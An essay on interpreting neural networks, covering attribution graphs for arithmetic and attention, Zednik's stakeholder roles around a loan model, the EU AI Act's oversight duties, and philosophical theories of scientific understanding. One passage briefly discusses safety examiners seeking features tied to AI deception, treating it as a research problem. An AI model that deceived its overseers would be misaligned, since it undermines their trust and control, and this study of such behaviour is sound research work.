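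The map shows that the path in the graph of 36+59 follows a general pattern. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed lookup table features, which feed sum features, which feed the answer. Someone who knows this pattern can predict that 37+58 will use a different lookup table feature but arrive at the same last digit. The map comes much closer to functional transparency than any single graph does, because it covers a whole class of inputs, including problems nobody has traced individually.

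It still falls short in several ways. The map shows only direct connections, not those that pass through attention. It also describes the replacement model, which may not add in quite the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues found many overlapping heuristics rather than a short procedure, and almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers. Knowing the algorithm here means knowing the main kinds of feature and how they connect, which is less tidy than the "high-level, logical rules" in Creel's definition.

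A map based on sums can also miss other uses of the same parts. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This is good evidence that a mechanism can work across tasks, but a study limited to prompts that look like arithmetic would have missed it.

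### Circuits for a whole task

Another line of circuit research starts with a task instead of a prompt. Researchers calculate how much each edge contributes on each of many examples, then average the scores to obtain one circuit that covers all of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers who do this assume, without testing, that a single mechanism carries out the task. Suppose the network uses one path on half of the examples and a different path on the other half. The average will contain both paths at half strength, and the resulting circuit will describe a computation the network never performs.

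*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs more cautiously. It keeps one fact fixed, varies the wording of the prompt, and discards any feature whose response changes direction between wordings. It then combines each feature's scores into a measure of breadth, which is higher for features that recur across wordings, and a measure of peak strength, which is higher for features with a strong effect on any single wording. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of two wordings has the same ordinary average as one that scores 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The breadth measure gives them 1 and 0.5, while the peak-strength measure gives them 1 and about 1.4. A reader can then distinguish features tied to the fact from features tied to a particular wording. This is an advance on a single graph, but it is still far from explaining how the model retrieves facts in general.

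### Explaining where the model attends

All of these methods miss something important if they treat attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from its earlier occurrence, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs for such prompts as "essentially useless".

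*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the missing explanation. Attention consists of many separate units called heads. A head scores how much one token should attend to another by multiplying a vector from the attending token (the query) by a vector from the other token (the key). If researchers write both vectors as sums of features, the product becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, and the largest terms explain the score. In the Aunt Sally case, some of the relevant heads gave high scores to the name of an aunt or uncle. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that selected option B responded to a feature that marks correct answers.

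They also found heads that do similar work on very different prompts. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude uses one set of heads that respond when a statement fits and another set that respond when it does not. The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Surprisingly, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question. Because this mechanism works on such different prompts, it is more like part of the model's algorithm than part of a single run, and the researchers could recognise it only by comparing prompts. But to identify which heads carry each edge, they used a different kind of feature, and the edges that pass through the multi-layer perceptrons are no longer linear. They warn that these edges may be more specific to the prompt than those in the original graphs.

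Other researchers are looking for better units than the head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a replacement for the attention layers and recovers cleaner versions of several known types of head. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone make graphs of the language model Qwen3-1.7B with such units as nodes.

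*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the network instead. In a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse, accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than in the ordinary version. The resulting explanations are simpler, but they explain the altered network, not the original.

Finding the heads involved in a behaviour does not reveal the rule they follow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads on a wide range of text. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to have a more general role, which they loosely describe as finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat. Another head seemed to pick out the wrong city in sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country. When one city was foreign,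 the head attended from the country's name more to that city than to any of the others in 98% of 185 sentences. In ordinary text, however, many examples did not clearly fit this rule.

Even a simple rule can have an exception that individual examples do not reveal. One head helps process years, which the model splits into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". Every example that Luger and colleagues traced was consistent with a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried one year after another in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A rule inferred from the traced examples would therefore have been wrong about the last thirteen years.

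## Explanations for different stakeholders: Zednik's use of Marr's levels

Creel considers only skilled people with full access to a system, but most people who deal with a neural network lack that skill or access. A bank clerk, a rejected loan applicant and a regulator may all find the same network opaque, but they lack different knowledge and need it for different purposes. Zednik therefore thinks it may be better to speak of many black box problems than of one. To work out what would solve each problem, he borrows Marr's levels of analysis from cognitive science, where researchers have long tried to explain the brain, a system that nobody designed.

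### Marr's three levels and Zednik's four questions

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers study any information-processing system at three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system realizes them.

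One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use to show how the levels differ. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying to the next column. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. Two registers can therefore follow the same algorithm with different parts, or both add correctly while following different algorithms.

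Zednik derives four questions from this scheme, two of them at the computational level. A what-question asks for a description of the system's behaviour as a function f from its input states to its output states. A why-question asks how that behaviour relates to the world. The inputs and outputs represent things in the environment, and some regularity f′ connects those things. Answering the why-question requires showing that f corresponds to f′. The cash register is useful because f, which leads from key presses to a number on the display, matches f′, which leads from the prices of the goods to the amount the customer owes.

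A how-question belongs to the algorithmic level. It is about the states between input and output and the transitions from one to the next. A where-question is about which physical components realize those states.

Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Someone who asks why Claude answered "Austin" may want to hear about the step through Texas, but for Zednik that step answers a how-question. The answer to his why-question is that Austin is the capital of the state where Dallas is, and that Claude's outputs track facts of this kind.

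### Six roles around a loan system

Zednik connects these questions to people using a list of roles from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), who argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying for whom. He applies the list to a system that estimates the risk of lending someone money and was trained on earlier applicants' personal data and repayment records.

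| Role | Person in the loan example | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The bank teller who enters the data and receives the result | What | The input and output variables, including the date format the system accepts |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why | The degree of financial risk that an output such as 0.794 represents |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why | The facts about the applicant that contributed to the decision, such as a low income |
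| Data-subject | An earlier applicant whose record is in the training data | Why | The personal information that the stored data represent |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer checking for discrimination | Why | Any link the system has learned between, say, a foreign place of birth and high risk |
| Creator | An engineer who builds or maintains the system | How, and sometimes where | The internal variables that lead from the inputs to the score, and the hardware that runs them |

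The creator's row needs the most explanation. Zednik expects such a system to combine factors like age and income nonlinearly into categories of its own, rather than simply add them up. He supposes, for example, that one category roughly matches the trait "foolhardy". The system might put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme into this category, although a bank employee would notice nothing unusual about the person. An engineer who wanted to change how the system treats such applicants would probably have to find the category and work out its effect on the score.

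Where-questions also mainly concern creators, who may have to choose specialised chips or recover data from a self-driving car after a fatal crash. But an applicant or a regulator can also have reason to ask which country a "cloud" service stores data in, because countries regulate stored data differently.

The data-subject fits Zednik's scheme least well. A data-subject may want to know which of their personal details a bank has stored. Zednik calls this a why-question because it concerns what the data represent. That classification stretches his definition, because the person is not asking whether the system's behaviour corresponds to a regularity in the world.

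The roles do not correspond to fixed groups of people. In Tomsett and colleagues' example of a route-planning app, the driver is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. They also disagreed among themselves about whether the executor of a medical recommendation is the doctor or the patient.

### Looking outward

Stakeholders in four of the six roles ask why-questions. Zednik concludes that for many stakeholders, making a system transparent means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned or operates, rather than looking inside it.

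He illustrates this with a well-known but probably apocryphal story about a network that learns to distinguish photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. The photographers had taken all the pictures of friendly tanks in sunshine and all those of enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned to recognise the weather. Its answers on these photographs are correct, so a description of what it does doesn't reveal the fault, which is that f corresponds to the weather rather than to whose tank it is.

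A heatmap highlights the pixels that most influence the output. Here it would probably highlight clouds instead of tanks, which would be enough to warn an officer deciding whether to fire. This would also help a war crimes investigator, and it would matter to the crews of friendly tanks. None of these people would need to know about the network's neurons.

However, one of the methods Zednik recommends for making heatmaps works backwards through the network's weights and activations, so researchers look inside the network to get an answer about its environment. "Looking out" therefore describes what the answer to a why-question is about, not how people have to find it, so circuits may also help answer why-questions.

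Sometimes people can find the answer without looking inside the model. Ku and colleagues describe research that began from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next token. This suggested that they would do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Anyone who relies on a model to count can use this finding, but it does not show how a number's frequency interferes with the counting, which an engineer might need to know to fix the problem.

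People can learn only so much about a model from the outside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people fail to predict many of these models' capabilities from the training objective, the data and the architecture alone. Heatmaps are also limited, because they help only if the highlighted parts look like something a person recognises.

### Circuits as answers to how-questions

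Circuit studies mainly answer how-questions. The graph for 36+59 shows intermediate states, such as the pair of last digits and the approximate size of the sum, and the transitions that lead from them to 95. Zednik says creators need this form of answer.

Zednik's paper predates attribution graphs, and the two techniques he discusses for how-questions each lack something the graphs provide. In one study, researchers looked for units in an image-generating network that responded to recognisable things such as trees. When they switched off the tree units, the trees disappeared from the network's pictures of churches. This worked because a few units were responsible for trees, but networks often spread a representation over many units.

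The other technique can handle such distributed representations. Researchers wanted to know how a network that reads from left to right evaluates expressions such as (5-((2-3)+7)). If it works out each bracket as it closes, it should hold -1 after reading the 3. If it drops the brackets, reverses signs where necessary and keeps a running total, it should hold 5-2+3, or 6, at that point. The researchers trained secondary networks to read a value from the first network's activity, and the results fitted the running total better. But the researchers had to think of both strategies in advance, and Zednik saw no clear way to use the secondary networks to change what the first one did.

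Researchers can use an attribution graph to study patterns spread over many neurons, find steps they had not listed beforehand, and then suppress those steps. For creators, the ability to suppress steps matters most, since Zednik assigns them how-questions because they have to intervene.

A circuit study does not automatically answer a how-question, though. A diagram that only marks the important components comes closer to answering a where-question. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues mainly object that many studies find components with a causal effect on a behaviour without specifying what each component does. For example, researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study showed that this did not mean changing those layers would edit the fact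 as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers may have misjudged the layers' role because they had not set out the computation step by step.

### When a circuit answers an examiner's question

Zednik is inconsistent about which questions examiners ask. In the body of his paper they ask why-questions, but in the conclusion he groups them with creators as people who ask how-questions. The loan system suggests that both descriptions can be right.

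Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the system treats foreign-born applicants as risky. If the application form includes a place of birth, the regulator can submit the same application twice, changing only that entry. If the scores differ, the regulator has an answer for that application without needing a circuit explanation.

Even if the form does not ask for a place of birth, the system could infer it from an applicant's name and address. If the regulator changes the address and the score changes, the network may have used the address as a sign of origin or of something else, such as local house prices. The test alone cannot distinguish the two, but a circuit might. If features for certain names and addresses activate a feature for foreign-born applicants, and that feature raises the risk score, then explaining how the system works also shows which regularity it tracks.

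The regulator would need good evidence that the label is correct, since a feature that seems to represent foreign birth might really respond to people who have recently moved. The researchers would also have to show that suppressing the feature in the original network lowers the score, and that the feature plays the same role for many applicants. Circuit evidence can support a finding of discrimination much better than it can rule one out. If a graph for one applicant contains no such feature, that is weak evidence that the system is fair, because the replacement model or the pruning may have left the feature out.

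Examiners also include people who test a system's safety, and they may have to settle a question at the computational level before any circuit is useful to them. He, Achterberg and colleagues show this with deception. At the implementation level, researchers can look for the parts of a model that support deceptive behaviour. At the algorithmic level, they can ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive. At the computational level, someone has to define what counts as lying for an AI system and when the system has succeeded at it. They describe this level as perhaps primary and relatively unexplored. If a feature became active whenever a model produced a false statement, an examiner could not yet call it a deception feature, because the model might be mistaken or writing fiction.

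### What a loan applicant could do with a circuit

A rejected loan applicant would usually learn little of use from a circuit. Zhou and Danks (2020) point out in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that people affected by a system can control at most its inputs, so they need to know how a different input would have changed the result. They can know this without knowing the system's internal procedure. For example, a system that computes x² − y² might square both numbers and then subtract, or it might multiply x + y by x − y, but anyone who knows the formula can predict the effect of any change without knowing which method the system uses. Similarly, an applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan can act on that, whereas a diagram of features would not show what to change.

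Zednik thinks applicants may have a right to know which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system represents or processes them. His "foolhardy" category is an exception. If the network rejected someone because it had classed them as foolhardy, that internal category is itself one of the factors. A list of inputs would leave out the assumption the applicant most wants to dispute, that a past fraud victim is reckless with money.

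Even then, the applicant would probably need help to use the evidence. Tomsett and colleagues point out that when a defendant appeals against a bail decision, the defendant's lawyers become examiners of the system that informed it. An applicant's lawyer could do the same. The lender might resist, because the details are valuable property and because applicants who know exactly how a system works can tailor their applications to it.

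### Goals, roles and values

Zhou and Danks think that people's goals, not their roles, determine what they need to know about a system. They describe three broad groups. Engineers want to build or change the system and need to know its internal causal process. Anyone who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an Engineer, whatever their job. Users want to achieve something with the system and need to know its functions and the conditions under which it works. Affectees, the people affected by the system, need to know which inputs make a difference.

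This handles the regulator better than Zednik's scheme does. A regulator who only compares scores needs the same kind of knowledge as an applicant, while a regulator who wants to know whether the network infers people's origin has an Engineer's goal. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) adds that role-based schemes tend to confuse people's needs with their expertise. For example, an auditor without a developer's training could want the same detail about individual features as a developer.

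Zednik could answer that his framework sets a standard rather than describing what individuals want. He acknowledges that two people in the same role may differ in knowledge and preferences, and deliberately leaves this aside. A teller may be curious about circuits, but a bank that explains only the inputs and outputs has still told its tellers what the job requires. Zhou and Danks also accept that people's goals usually correspond to their roles. Goals seem more basic than roles, but roles are easier to write into a company's procedures or a law.

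Kasirzadeh (2021) makes a different criticism in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*. Zednik matches techniques to what people need to know, and Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out social and ethical values and the stakeholders who judge systems by them, such as ethicists, social scientists and policy makers. The paper's main example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. If the true explanation is that she is a woman, Kasirzadeh says it is not a good explanation, even if Nora understands it, because gender should not have counted.

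That seems to conflate the quality of an explanation with the quality of the decision it explains. "Because she is a woman" would be an excellent explanation of a bad decision, and an examiner would need to hear it. Kasirzadeh's argument is stronger for questions about a system's design. One system for allocating health care measured how much patients would benefit by predicting what their care would cost, which led to harmful decisions about Black patients. A perfect circuit for predicting costs would not have revealed the mistake, because the network did what its designers had trained it to do. The error was their choice of what to measure. Finding it required asking whether f′ was the right regularity to track, and none of Zednik's four questions clearly covers that.

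### Whether the levels separate in a trained network

Zednik's scheme places circuits at the algorithmic level, whereas Ku and colleagues place them at the implementation level. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as physical. For Zednik, the implementation of a network is its hardware, and an artificial neuron is a variable that the hardware calculates. Ku and colleagues treat artificial neurons as the counterpart of biological ones, which makes a circuit in a network similar to a circuit in a brain. They also concede that the distinction between the two levels is less clear in neural networks.

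A more serious difficulty is that researchers cannot simply read the algorithmic level off a network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with its vectors as the representations and its whole calculation as the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the full record of a network's calculation on an input x amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y but is rarely a good explanation.

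Once researchers interpret a network, they can describe its procedure at different levels of abstraction. Several groups studying networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the confusion arose because these groups compared networks without separating levels of abstraction. The networks' circuits differ, but at a more abstract level they share one solution. The paper calls this solution an algorithm but assigns it to Marr's computational level, which shows how hard it is to separate that level from the algorithmic one.

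*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) concludes that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic. Zednik can accept this, since he already holds that many different sets of elements are equally real and legitimate in explanations. His four questions can remain distinct even if the levels overlap, but the overlap makes his advice to creators less definite. An engineer who asks how a network adds could get an answer about neurons, features or whole layers, and the word "how" does not determine which would be useful.

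Vilas and colleagues propose that findings at one level should guide the choice at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what the parts did only after forming hypotheses about the steps the task requires. Working upwards from a complete map of neural connections has been less successful. He, Achterberg and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and connections, but this has not enabled them to explain its behaviour. They recommend that each study state which level its main claim belongs to, since few studies could cover all three. This would also help readers outside the field, who could otherwise mistake a finding about where a model processes something for an account of what it is doing.

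### What European law requires an overseer to understand

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to support one group of stakeholders' need for understanding, that of the people who oversee the systems in use. In the wording as amended in July 2026, given on the European Commission's page for *Article 14*, providers must supply a system so that its overseers are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

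In Zednik's terms, this mostly concerns what- and why-questions. An overseer of the loan system has to know what it can and cannot do and what a score of 0.794 means. Zednik links intervention to how-questions, but a person can press a stop button or overrule a score without knowing how the system produced it. The article mentions taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available" when interpreting outputs. Circuit tools could count among these if they helped an overseer interpret a result, but the article does not require an overseer to understand a circuit.

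These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for systems embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 14 is in Section 2.

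Companies will need the extra time to decide what "properly understand" means in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. The tank story suggests that an overseer should at least know the network's most important limitation, which is that it fails when the weather changes. Knowing only that the network labelled every test photograph correctly would not be enough. Engineers might discover this limitation by tracing a circuit, but they could explain it to the overseer in one sentence.

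## Scientific understanding: de Regt's account and its rivals

A law can require people to understand a system without defining understanding. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science avoided the question of what understanding is. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic again, was wary of tying it to understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he associated understanding with a sense of satisfaction that a bad explanation can also produce. Interest in understanding revived partly because the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that a person can have this feeling without understanding, and vice versa.

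Philosophers now disagree mainly about what a person needs, besides an explanation, to understand a phenomenon. Anyone can download a published attribution graph, so for circuit studies the question is what else a reader must have or be able to do.

### De Regt: explanations from intelligible theories

In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005), de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible. They held that which theories meet it depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt developed the idea in a 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, whose main definitions appear in a review by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. According to the book, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that meets two conditions:

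1. The explanation is based on an intelligible theory.
2. It is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with what people observe, and internally consistent.

De Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that help them use it, which might include simplicity, familiarity or being easy to picture. Using a theory, in his sense, means constructing explanatory models with it, which takes judgement and skill. A theory that suits one group's skills may therefore be unintelligible to another. De Regt supports this with nearly three centuries of physics, in which mechanical models and visualizable theories helped scientists in some periods but not in others.

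He also offers a test for intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without performing exact calculations. His standard illustration is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a large number of moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed container of fixed size makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Shrinking the container at constant temperature also raises the pressure, because the molecules reach the walls more often. A physicist who can reason like this finds the theory intelligible. Someone who can only put numbers into the gas equation may get every pressure right without seeing why heating the gas should raise it.

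Someone who has only a list of a network's weights fails this test, because they can't foresee its outputs without calculating them. An attribution graph can put a researcher in a position more like the physicist's. In the acronym example, someone who sees that features for "Digital" support the features that promote "DA" can expect, without calculating, that suppressing the "Digital" features will weaken the "DA" ones.

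It is less obvious what the theory is in a circuit study. De Regt does not require equations. He accepts that psychology and sociology rely only on "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles", and circuit research has principles of roughly this kind, such as the assumptions that networks represent concepts as directions and that components add their results to a running total. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this leniency fits poorly with de Regt's reason for excluding intelligent design, which is that nobody can use its principles to construct specific, empirically adequate explanations. Circuit research seems to meet this requirement, since researchers construct specific explanations and check them by intervention.

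De Regt and Zednik both make success relative to people, but Zednik asks what someone in a given role needs to know, while de Regt asks what scientists with given skills can do. The same graph could be intelligible to one engineer but not to another with the same job, perhaps because only the first has learned the concepts that specialists use.

The review also objects that an ad hoc story could meet all of de Regt's conditions. For example, the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying digits from right to left is intelligible and consistent, and it fits every correct answer the model gives, but it is false. De Regt could reply that an empirically adequate explanation must also fit the results of interventions. If the model carried digits, the tens digit would depend on whether the last digits produce a carry, so suppressing the last-digit features should have disrupted the rest of the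 calculation, but the path that estimates the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. This reply works only if scientists apply the empirical condition strictly, and de Regt allows them to weigh it differently from case to case.

*Understanding Physics* (2021) instead criticizes de Regt's theory for leaving out what-questions, which ask what something is rather than why it happens. "What does this feature represent?" seems to be such a question, and a circuit explanation is of little use to someone who cannot answer it.

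### Strevens: grasping a correct explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. This requires grasping that the facts in the explanation hold and that these facts stand in the right relation to one another and to what they explain.

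Strevens argues that grasping an explanation takes more than knowledge. Suppose, for simplicity, that Newton's theory of gravity is correct, and that someone knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows every part of a correct explanation, but Strevens concludes that they do not understand Kepler's laws if they cannot see how the entailment works.

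Strevens also requires the explanation to be correct. Some creationists believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every step of this account, but they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the account is wrong. Strevens can therefore reject the carrying story about Claude simply because it is false. He allows idealised explanations to count as correct, which matters for circuits described with an approximate model.

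De Regt and Dieks hold that understanding requires the ability to construct explanations, and Strevens considers this requirement much too strong. Many people understand the tides but lack the physical imagination or mathematics to construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics. He grants that this ability is strong evidence of understanding. He also thinks that people can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards yet be able to explain it only by showing others the orrery.

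The weak point of Strevens's 2013 account is grasping, which he describes as a direct mental apprehension and does not try to analyse. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) offers an analysis on which, roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. This makes grasping easier to test, but it makes understanding depend on an ability, which the 2013 account had tried to avoid.

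### Khalifa: well-grounded knowledge of explanations

Kareem Khalifa doubts that philosophers need a separate theory of understanding. In *EMU Defended*, he restates a challenge to his colleagues, which is that ideas about how people know scientific explanations can capture anything philosophically relevant about scientific understanding. His 2017 book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, develops this into a theory in which understanding comes in degrees.

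One way to understand something better is to grasp more of what Khalifa calls its explanatory nexus, the set of its correct explanations and the relations between them. The relations matter because the same causes can combine in different ways. In the addition circuit, for example, the last digits and the approximate size of the sum both help explain why Claude answers 95. Someone who knew this but thought the size estimate depended on the last digits would understand the answer less well than someone who knew that the two paths run in parallel.

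The other way is for a person's grasp to come closer to scientific knowledge. On Khalifa's account, this requires considering plausible alternative explanations, comparing them using good methods and evidence, and forming beliefs based on the comparison. For the addition circuit, the alternatives include carrying digits and recalling a memorised answer. A researcher who has seen the results of interventions that count against these alternatives has a better grasp than a reader who accepts the published diagram on trust.

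According to Ylikoski's (2019) review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa argues that knowing an explanation already requires certain abilities, and that understanding requires the same ones. If so, understanding involves no special skill beyond those needed to know the explanation properly.

Ylikoski finds Khalifa's theory too abstract because it leaves readers to supply their own account of explanation. He writes, "A shallow theory of explanation implies a thin theory of understanding." He also thinks Khalifa neglects how hard it is to relate a scientific representation to what it represents. This criticism is especially relevant to circuits, because a person can understand an attribution graph perfectly and still be wrong about how closely it matches the original network.

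### Hills: a set of abilities

Alison Hills, by contrast, makes abilities central in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and make both inferences in similar cases.

Hills argues mainly from testimony. If a reliable expert tells someone that a certain reason explains a certain fact, the listener may come to know that it does but still be unable to apply the reason to any other case. The listener then seems to lack something important, which Hills calls understanding. Strevens uses Kepler's laws to make a similar point, but he concludes that understanding requires seeing how the explanation works, whereas Hills requires the ability to use it.

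Sullivan denies that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle. In *Understanding: not know-how*, she accepts that understanding involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that these are the same cognitive abilities people have when they know ordinary facts. If she is right, Hills has listed the correct abilities but misclassified them. Sullivan's objection doesn't affect the list, which is probably more useful than the classification for assessing a circuit researcher.

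### A correct diagram and a changed input

Suppose a researcher has a correct diagram of how a network adds 36 and 59. She can recite that a feature for the last digits 6 and 9 promotes sums ending in 5, that other features put the sum at about 92, and that together they favour 95. If a colleague asks what the network will do with 36+58, she can guess that it will answer 94, because she knows arithmetic and knows that the network usually adds correctly. But she cannot say which steps will change. Someone who understood the diagram would expect a feature for 6 and 8 to replace the one for 6 and 9 and to promote sums ending in 4, while the estimate of the sum's size would hardly change.

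The researcher's correct guess shows that predicting a competent network's answers is a poor test of whether someone understands how it works. The colleague's question is fair only if the diagram contains enough information to answer it, and a graph of one prompt by itself does not. So suppose the labels describe how the features behave on all two-digit sums, and the network follows the same pattern on both problems.

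De Regt would probably say that the researcher does not understand how the network adds. *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and she lacks this ability. His 2017 test is less decisive, because recognising consequences without calculation is enough for intelligibility but may not be necessary. So the diagram could be intelligible to her in some other way, although de Regt offers no other criterion. His account is also mainly about scientific communities, so her field could understand the network's addition even if she does not.

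His more recent work on AI supports the negative verdict. According to the notes for *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, a Brain Inspired podcast interview about understanding in machines and humans, his account of understanding requires both a theory-based explanation and the skills to work productively with the theory. The researcher has the explanation but lacks the skills. De Regt has also worked with Kristian Barman and others on a proposed benchmark for scientific understanding, which tests whether people or AI systems can retrieve information, produce explanations and infer how things would differ in other circumstances. The researcher would do well at retrieving information but badly at inferring how things would differ.

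For Strevens, if she has only memorised the diagram's labels, she does not understand, like someone who knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but cannot see how. If she can see how the two paths lead to 95, then on his 2013 account she understands why the network gave that answer, even though she cannot work out the next case. His 2024 account makes it harder to maintain that she could have this understanding and still be unable to work out the next case. To grasp the property of having last digits 6 and 9, she must be able to recognise when two numbers have it. A researcher who can do this should at least notice that 36 and 58 do not.

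Khalifa would grant the researcher some understanding if her belief in the diagram rests on a proper comparison with the alternatives. Whether that is enough depends on the context. His example is his own understanding of why his car moves, which consists of little more than knowing how to press the gas pedal. That counts as understanding by the standards of ordinary driving but not by those of a repair shop. Similarly, the researcher might know enough to describe the circuit to a journalist but not to fix a fault in it.

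But someone who knows the explanation probably has some idea about the changed input. Khalifa holds that an explanation must cite something that makes a difference to what it explains. If the pair 6 and 9 explains why the answer ends in 5, a different pair would, other things being equal, have led to a different ending. A person who cannot draw even this conclusion has probably learned a sentence about the circuit without knowing the explanation it expresses.

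Hills gives the clearest negative verdict, because her list of abilities includes drawing conclusions about similar cases. Beisbart's conditions lead to the same result, because they include the ability to draw inferences with the explanation.

The accounts therefore mostly agree about someone who can only repeat the labels. They disagree mainly about someone who follows the explanation of 36+59 completely but cannot extend it. The stricter standard is surely right for engineers, because they study circuits in order to change what a network does on inputs that nobody has tried. Others can also check whether someone meets it. A research group can ask its members to predict the effect of an intervention before running it, but nobody can directly observe whether a colleague has grasped a diagram. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made a related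 distinction between explanation, which shows a thing's actual connections, and understanding, which places it "in a network of possibility".

### Understanding an answer and understanding a network

Strevens could reply that the colleague's question tests a different kind of understanding. He distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding with a theory, which is the ability to use the theory to explain a range of things. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning, in the second sense, but the chemists who believed it did not understand why things burn, because the theory was false. Conversely, the researcher may understand why the network answered 95 but be unable to explain anything else with the circuit description.

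Epistemologists draw a related distinction between explanatory and objectual understanding. Explanatory understanding is understanding why a particular thing happened or holds, such as why Claude answered "Austin". Objectual understanding is understanding a subject or system as a whole, such as quantum mechanics or Claude itself, by grasping how its parts and the facts about it are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig, who did much to draw attention to objectual understanding, describes it as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about a subject. He argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than truth, justification or any combination of its parts.

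Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, adds that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because scientific understanding comes partly from models and idealisations that distort their subjects. If so, a researcher might still understand a network through a description that contains some falsehoods, such as one based on an imitation of the network.

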